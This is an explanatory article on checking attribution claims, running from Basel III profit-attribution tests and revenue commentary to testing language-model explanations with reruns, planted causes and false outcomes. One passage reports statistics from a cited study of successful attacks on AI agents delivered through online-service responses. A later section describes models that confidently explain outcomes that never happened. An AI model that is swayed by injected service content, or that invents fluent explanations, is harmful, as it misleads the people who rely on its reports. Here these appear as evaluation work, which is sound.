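Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that US regulators proposed in March 2026 to keep the test but attach no automatic consequences to it for three years. *The Basel endgame*, a commentary by the software company ActiveViam, adds that the proposal drops the rank correlation. This may not help hedged desks much, because in Zanders' simulation the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was more sensitive to hedging than the rank correlation was. Without the rank correlation, the test would also pass a model that produces the right figures on the wrong days.

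### What a matching total leaves open

The Basel test compares only totals, so despite its name it doesn't check an attribution. Suppose a desk gains 5 million euros in a day. One report attributes 3 million to interest rates and 2 million to credit spreads, while another attributes 1 million to rates and 4 million to spreads. Both reports give the same total, so the test can't show which is right, even if they differ this way on all 250 days.

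For the same reason, a matching total can't help anyone choose among the splits of the 560 that leave no residual.

Still, the Basel test is repeated daily, unlike most reviews of commentary. Errors can cancel by luck on one day, but the effect of a missing driver is unlikely to stay hidden for 250 days. KPMG explains that the original 2016 version of the test capped the variance of the daily gap between the two profit figures at 20 percent of the variance of the hypothetical profit. A finance department could similarly keep the residual from every month's commentary. Residuals of +40 in March and −40 in April cancel in the annual total, but their variance shows that the explanations missed something in both months.

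### Checks that need only the text and its figures

A reviewer should start by breaking a written explanation into claims. For example, "Higher volume, driven by the campaign, added 360" states both an amount and a cause, and a reviewer who confirms the amount can easily accept the cause without checking it. The reviewer then notes whether each claim concerns the calculation, the causes in the world or a model's computation. This exposes unsupported claims, but it can't reveal a driver that the text never mentions.

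The reviewer then asks for the baseline, the list of drivers and the convention for dividing the interaction among them. Without these, a sentence such as "price added 260" has no definite meaning. The list also lets the reviewer see which drivers the explanation leaves out. A writer can still choose a convention for its flattering result and then disclose it, but a firm can prevent this by fixing the convention before the results arrive.

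Both sides of a comparison should also use the same data. The Basel rules let a bank align the market data behind its two profit figures if the data come from different suppliers or times of day, but not if the alignment would hide a missing driver. A finance department has a similar mismatch when its budget and accounts use different exchange rates.

The next step is to **recompute every sign and amount**, preferably with a program, because language models are much more reliable at describing computed figures than at calculating them. The amounts need checking one by one and as a sum, since each check finds errors that the other misses, though neither shows whether the formula suits the question.

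If the explanation ranks the drivers, the reviewer checks that the ranking is the same for every order in which the drivers can be changed. This catches rankings that depend on the order chosen. The ranking could still change with a different list of drivers, which this test doesn't check.

Finally, the writer should **state the residual**, the amount left unexplained, separately for the calculation and the causes. The revenue formula has a residual of zero, but a company may have evidence about the causes of only 300 of the 560, which leaves 260 unexplained. Giving both figures makes it harder to present a complete calculation as a complete explanation. A writer can still hide the residual under a name such as "market conditions", so any driver that nobody measured independently should count as part of it.

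These checks take minutes for a short text, so a firm can run them every month. They provide little evidence about causes or a model's computation, because testing those requires an experiment.

### Running the change instead of imagining it

An explanation that attributes an outcome to some factor implies that the outcome would have been different without that factor. The direct test is to change only that factor and rerun the process. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should use this test when explaining why AI agents fail at long tasks.

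The usual method is to have a person or a language model read the record of a failed run and name the mistake that caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of the record can't distinguish a cause from something that just happened during the run. One study they cite found that poor checking of results, a supposed cause of failure, was also common in successful runs. Another defines the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the result, but it uses a language model to identify that mistake from the record and doesn't test the correction.

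Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing only the part of its history that, according to the explanation, caused the outcome, and letting it continue. Researchers can repair an error in the history, insert a new one, replace the text with harmless material of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that presented a model's own wrong statements, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then explicitly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often, an effect that could not have been measured from the original record alone.

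In the first of two cautionary measurements, Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on AI agents and found that 84.9 percent of the successful ones had reached the agent through responses from online services. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6 percent of all the test cases delivered the attack that way. Similarly, a company can't credit its website with 85 percent of its growth if 85 percent of its customers have always ordered there. When the researchers adjusted for the type of attack and behavior, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show a difference in either direction.

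In the second measurement, the researchers tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run. They used 24 states of a simulated task in which the agent's tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed set of rules. Five restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same throughout, so comparing only final scores would have missed the problem.

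From this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp derive a reporting standard with two parts:

- A claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should come with results from runs in which researchers changed that thing. A method that estimates the effect without such runs is acceptable if researchers have validated it on cases where somebody did run the change, and if they report its uncertainty.
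- Researchers should report how closely a restored run with an unedited history matches the original, because otherwise a difference may come from the restoration and not from the edit.

The argument for the standard is stronger than the evidence so far. Pakhomov and Nijkamp state that neither measurement applies the standard, and they have not yet run the experiment they designed in detail to apply it. The measurements do show how both an explanation based on records and a careless rerun can go wrong.

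The same procedure works for a number that a language model produced. Suppose a model forecasts revenue of 1,700 and names the marketing campaign as its main reason. An analyst reruns the same prompt ten times and gets results between 1,640 and 1,750. The analyst then removes the campaign from the prompt and gets results between 1,650 and 1,740. The campaign made no visible difference, so the model's explanation was probably false.

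The unchanged reruns are essential because commercial models often give different answers to the same request. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model on an outside service, none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. All 34 answers matched when they used a system they controlled.

The analyst also has to change everything that depends on the edited input. If the price in the prompt drops from 12 to 10 but the revenue total stays at 1,560, the test measures how the model handles contradictory data. A rerun can miss a real influence if the prompt contains the same information twice. For example, removing the campaign from the list of events may change nothing if a sales note still mentions it.

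An analyst can rerun the model to test a claim about its computation, or rerun the spreadsheet to test a claim about the arithmetic. For example, rerunning the spreadsheet with a price of 10 and 130 units gives 1,300, which confirms that price adds 260 at this year's volume. Neither test shows how many units customers would have bought at a price of 10, which requires evidence from outside the records.

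### Planting a cause in the company's own data

Researchers have planted causes in simulations and data pipelines to see whether agents find them. A finance department can do the same before it relies on a model for commentary. It can copy last year's records, change something specific, such as one region's discount, recalculate all the totals and ask the model why revenue changed. Since the department knows the answer, it can check whether the model named the right driver, gave the right amount and opened the tables that contain the evidence.

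The test should plant two causes in some of the copies, because a model that can find a single cause may still misjudge how much of a change each of two causes produced. Other copies should have no planted cause, to check whether the model invents one.

This test identifies models that can't trace a change through the company's data. Passing it doesn't show that a model will recognize a cause that isn't recorded there, such as a competitor's closure. The planted changes may also be easier to find than real ones, since whoever edits the records tends to make one clean change at a time.

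### Giving the model a false outcome

Another test would be to give the model a false outcome and ask it for an explanation. This is a proposal with less research behind it than the other tests. The closest design in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's paper is the harmless history of the same length, which separates the effect of a history's content from that of its length. Research on energy forecasts used a similar control, in which judges received a fluent explanation of the wrong forecast. A false outcome would instead test the model that writes the explanations, by measuring how much they depend on what actually happened.

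Suppose an analyst has transcripts of 100 earnings calls and the share price reaction to each. In one conversation, the analyst gives the model a transcript and the real reaction, such as a fall of 6 percent. In a separate conversation, the analyst gives it the same transcript and a false reaction, a rise of 6 percent. The analyst then counts how often the model confidently explains the real reactions and how often it confidently explains the false ones.

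| Confident explanations | Real outcome | False outcome | Chance that a confidently explained outcome is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 80% |

With these invented figures, Model A's confidence carries almost no information, because the model explains a rise as readily as a fall. Model B explains fewer of the real moves but is much more useful, because it often replies that it would not have predicted the move from the transcript.

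Explaining a false outcome is sometimes reasonable. A model, like a human analyst, has some reason to treat the figure in its prompt as correct, and an earnings call with record profits and cautious guidance could have led the share price to rise or fall. A good answer would say that both were possible. The scoring should therefore penalize unwarranted confidence and accept a cautious explanation, even of an outcome that did not occur.

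The false outcomes also have to be believable. If the analyst shuffles reactions among companies at random, an electricity supplier with a usually stable share price may be assigned a rise of 40 percent, and the model could identify it as false without understanding the transcript. Reversing the sign of each company's actual reaction keeps the size realistic. The calls should be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include how the shares moved.

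In a second version, the false outcome contradicts figures in the prompt. The model receives sales of 130 units at a price of 12, along with a statement that revenue fell. The only correct response is to point out the conflict. A model that explains the fall anyway is not using the figures, and a firm should not let it write commentary unsupervised.

Passing either version doesn't show that a model identifies the right causes. It might correctly identify a call as bad news and still attribute the outcome to the wrong sentence. Failing is more informative, because if a model explains everything equally well, readers can't tell when it is right.

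### Auditing a short commentary

Suppose a language model writes this about the company whose price rose from 10 to 12 and whose sales rose from 100 units to 130:

> Revenue rose 56 percent. Volume was the main driver, adding 360, while price added 260. The spring campaign brought in new customers, and the higher price did not put buyers off. These factors fully explain the growth.

| Claim | Test | Verdict |
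|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 56 percent | Ask for the baseline and recompute | Correct relative to last year, which the text should say |
| Volume was the main driver | Check every order | Correct for the formula in both orders |
| Volume added 360 and price added 260 | Recompute each amount and the sum | Wrong, because the amounts add up to 620 |
| The campaign brought in new customers | Compare regions with and without the campaign | Unsupported, and the records count units, not customers |
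| The higher price did not put buyers off | Estimate this year's sales at the old price | Unsupported, because sales might have risen more at 10 |
| These factors fully explain the growth | Calculate the residual | Wrong, because the amounts exceed the growth by 60 |

The error in the amounts is easy to miss because each figure is correct in one of the two orders, but adding them counts the interaction of 60 twice.

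The reviewer can also test how the model came to write about the campaign by changing this year's sales in the prompt. If sales are set to 100 units, volume has not grown, and a model that still credits the campaign with new customers is not basing that claim on sales. If sales are set to 70 units, the model may write that the campaign failed to attract buyers. The notes about the campaign are the same in every version, so they would then support neither explanation.

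A corrected commentary needs only the four figures and some restraint:

> Revenue rose by 560 from last year, to 1,560. If we count the price change first, the higher price added 200 and the higher volume added 360. Volume contributed more whichever change we count first. We have not yet tested whether the spring campaign raised sales, and we don't know how many units we would have sold at the old price.
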